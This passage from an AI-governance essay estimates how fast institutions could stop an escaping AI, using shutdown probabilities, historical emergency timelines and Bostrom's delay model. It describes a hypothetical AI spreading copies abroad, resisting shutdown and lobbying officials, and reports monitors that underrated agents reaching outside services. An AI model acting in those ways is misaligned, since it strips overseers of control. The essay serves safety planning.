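A quick stop also depends on accurate alerts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitor had underrated the seriousness. In some, the agent had not found the information it was searching for, and the review process treated this as evidence that the agent had never reached an outside service.

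### Why a known developer is easier to stop

A known developer has offices, managers and bank accounts, and a government can threaten all of them. The developer usually knows where its models are running and can switch them off. It also wants to stay in business, so it has a reason to obey even an order it dislikes. If the order was a mistake, the government can cancel it, as the Commerce Department did after 19 days.

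Institutions have none of these advantages against an AI that has spread to many machines. No single owner can shut it down, and the machines may be in countries that don't cooperate with one another. Control Room can refuse permission only to copies that request it. No one can recall a stolen model, which is why Wasil and colleagues put so much emphasis on preventing theft.

Suppose people have a 95% chance of shutting down any one site, independently of the others, and the AI survives if at least one site does. The AI's chance of survival then rises sharply with the number of sites.

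| Number of sites | Chance of shutting down all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

To have a 95% chance of closing all 50 sites, people would need a 99.9% chance of closing each one. They may not have to close them all, because an AI reduced to two or three small sites might be too weak to matter for years. But they would have to keep searching for it.

Slow physical accumulation makes an AI easier to stop in one respect, because an AI that needs large data centres and its own electricity supply has to put its most valuable resources at a few fixed addresses. An official can disconnect them there. A power station can't be moved, unlike a copy of a model, which can reach another country in hours. Officials could lose this advantage if delays in building large sites led the AI to use many small ones instead.

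### Ozone and COVID-19

Two earlier emergencies show how long institutions can take when many people must agree. The first is the thinning of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The second is the early spread of COVID-19. The table uses the United Kingdom as an example of a national response.

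| | Ozone | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | June 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their paper | 31 December 2019: the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| Alarm | May 1985: British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | 30 January 2020: the WHO declares an international emergency |
| Decision | September 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs | 23 March 2020: the UK government orders a lockdown |
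| Treaty takes effect | January 1989 | – |
| From the alarm to the last step shown | About 44 months | 53 days |

Forty-four months is more than three times the 14-month window, and it doesn't include the 11 years between the first warning and the discovery of the hole. The ozone layer could survive the delay, but people who missed an AI's point of no return would not be able to recover. A 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

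The ozone case also contains evidence against the sceptics. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole and nine years before the treaty, so it did not wait for visible harm or insist that everyone else act first. In March 1985, two months before the hole became public, governments signed a general agreement in Vienna to protect the ozone layer. This gave them a framework for negotiating limits when the hole was reported.

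The UK's response to COVID-19 was far quicker and still came too late for many people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. An independent panel reviewing the international response for the WHO described February 2020 as a lost month. The WHO had declared an emergency, but many governments did little until their own hospitals were in danger. Chinese authorities had closed off Wuhan on 23 January, a week before the declaration, so a government could act quickly if it thought the danger was immediate.

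A week mattered so much because infections were doubling every few days. Compute that doubles every six months, as in Gan's calibration, grows by only about 3% in a week. Slower growth means that each week of hesitation does less damage, so friction helps even if institutions get no faster. But an AI, unlike a virus, could hire lawyers or tell a minister that there is nothing to worry about.

### What three more months would buy

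Suppose that recognising the AI takes four months, agreeing on a response takes six (two more than in the last version of the example) and carrying it out takes six. In this case the sceptics are right, because the response takes 16 months and finishes in month 22, two months after the point of no return.

Now suppose friction adds three months to the visible part of the project. The point of no return moves to month 23, and the same response finishes a month before it. The institutions are no faster than before, and their response would have failed without the friction.

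But friction may also slow the responders. If it adds three months to their work, they finish in month 25 and are again two months late. In this example, they finish in time only if friction adds no more than a month to their response. A turbine shortage would hardly delay a court order, but a chip shortage could delay a government that needed its own AI to trace the suspect AI's purchases. A slow legal system could delay both the suspect AI's permits and the order to revoke them. Friction helps most when responders can skip it, such as an identity check or a waiting period that officials can extend with a signature.

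Nobody knows that the response would take exactly 16 months. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to take any time from six to 26 months. Then:

chance of success = (window − 6) / 20

Institutions have an 8/20 (40%) chance of acting in time with a 14-month window, and an 11/20 (55%) chance with a 17-month window. Friction that adds three months to the window therefore prevents the AI from getting past the point of no return in 15 cases out of 100.

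That gain depends on how the possible response times are spread out. In all three rows below, the average is 16 months.

| How long the response could take | Chance of success in 14 months | Chance of success in 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| Any time from 6 to 26 months, all equally likely | 40% | 55% |
| Always 16 months | 0% | 100% |
| One month in half of cases, 31 months in the other half | 50% | 50% |

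The last row may be the most realistic. Stopping a known company can take days or weeks, whereas a new treaty can take years, so three extra months might make no difference to either. The extra months help when a response falls in between, for example when several agencies have to trace a group of front companies and win a court case.

The gain also depends on which event closes the window. If the window closes when the AI can resist shutdown, it lasts four months in the running example, and three more months would raise the chance of success from zero to 5%. If it closes only when the AI has independent industrial capacity, it lasts 114 months, and any of these responses would arrive in time even without extra friction.

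Delay helps responders most when the AI can do little with the extra time. While its turbines are late, the AI could hire lobbyists, win customers who would object to a shutdown, or place copies of itself abroad. Each month this adds to the response lowers the chance of success in the first row by five percentage points. If the AI uses its three extra months to slow the responders by two months, the chance is 45% instead of 55%. If it slows them by four, the chance falls to 35%, and people would have been better off without the friction.

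### What people could do with the time

Even a timely response may only return people to where they started, with developers still unable to build a system like this one safely. Extra months are worth more if safety researchers use them well. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how the best delay for people alive today depends on how fast safety research progresses.

In Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence carries an initial risk p₀ of killing everyone. Safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate s, while people continue to die of other causes at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400 a year. The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is

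best delay = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is negative, people should not wait at all. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

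The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and there is little reason to keep waiting. A lower initial risk also shortens the best delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is only about eight months.

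The recommended launch dates depend on counting only people alive today, but the point about research speed doesn't. Three months of delay reduce a 20% risk to about 17% if the risk is falling at a rate of 50% a year, but only to just under 20% if it is falling by 5% a year.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. Physical friction may therefore help safety research, since an AI that is waiting for turbines already exists and the delay may fall in the most productive period. Researchers can benefit only if they have a copy to examine and some reason to think it needs examining.

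Bostrom warns that a badly planned pause could waste the extra time or make matters worse. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Research might move to less cooperative countries or military programmes. Chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A developer that pauses on its own avoids many of these problems, but only until its competitors catch up.

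Institutions could also try to act faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for institutional reform. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

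Slow organisational change could help or hurt. If hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, the economy takes longer to become dependent on it, and the window stays open longer. But if regulators change as slowly, they may still be using procedures that were too slow for last year's systems. The aim of reform is to speed up regulators without speeding up society's dependence on AI.

In the arithmetic above, a reform that cuts three months from every possible response raises the chance of success from 40% to 55%, as do three months of friction. Doing both raises it to 70%. Reform also has an advantage over friction, because it doesn't give the AI three more months to hire lobbyists or spread copies of itself.

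Many of the preparedness studies' recommendations would shorten the response. Agreed thresholds would reduce argument about whether an incident is serious enough to require a response. Regular drills would expose a faulty automatic stop before anyone needs it. Wasil and colleagues also suggest placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants, so that a warning would not have to start with an email to a public inbox.

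Nobody has measured how many months such reforms would save, and the figure of three is only an illustration. The reforms would also have to be in place before the first sign of accumulation in month 6. If a government starts writing its emergency plan in month 12, the time spent writing it adds to the decision lag.
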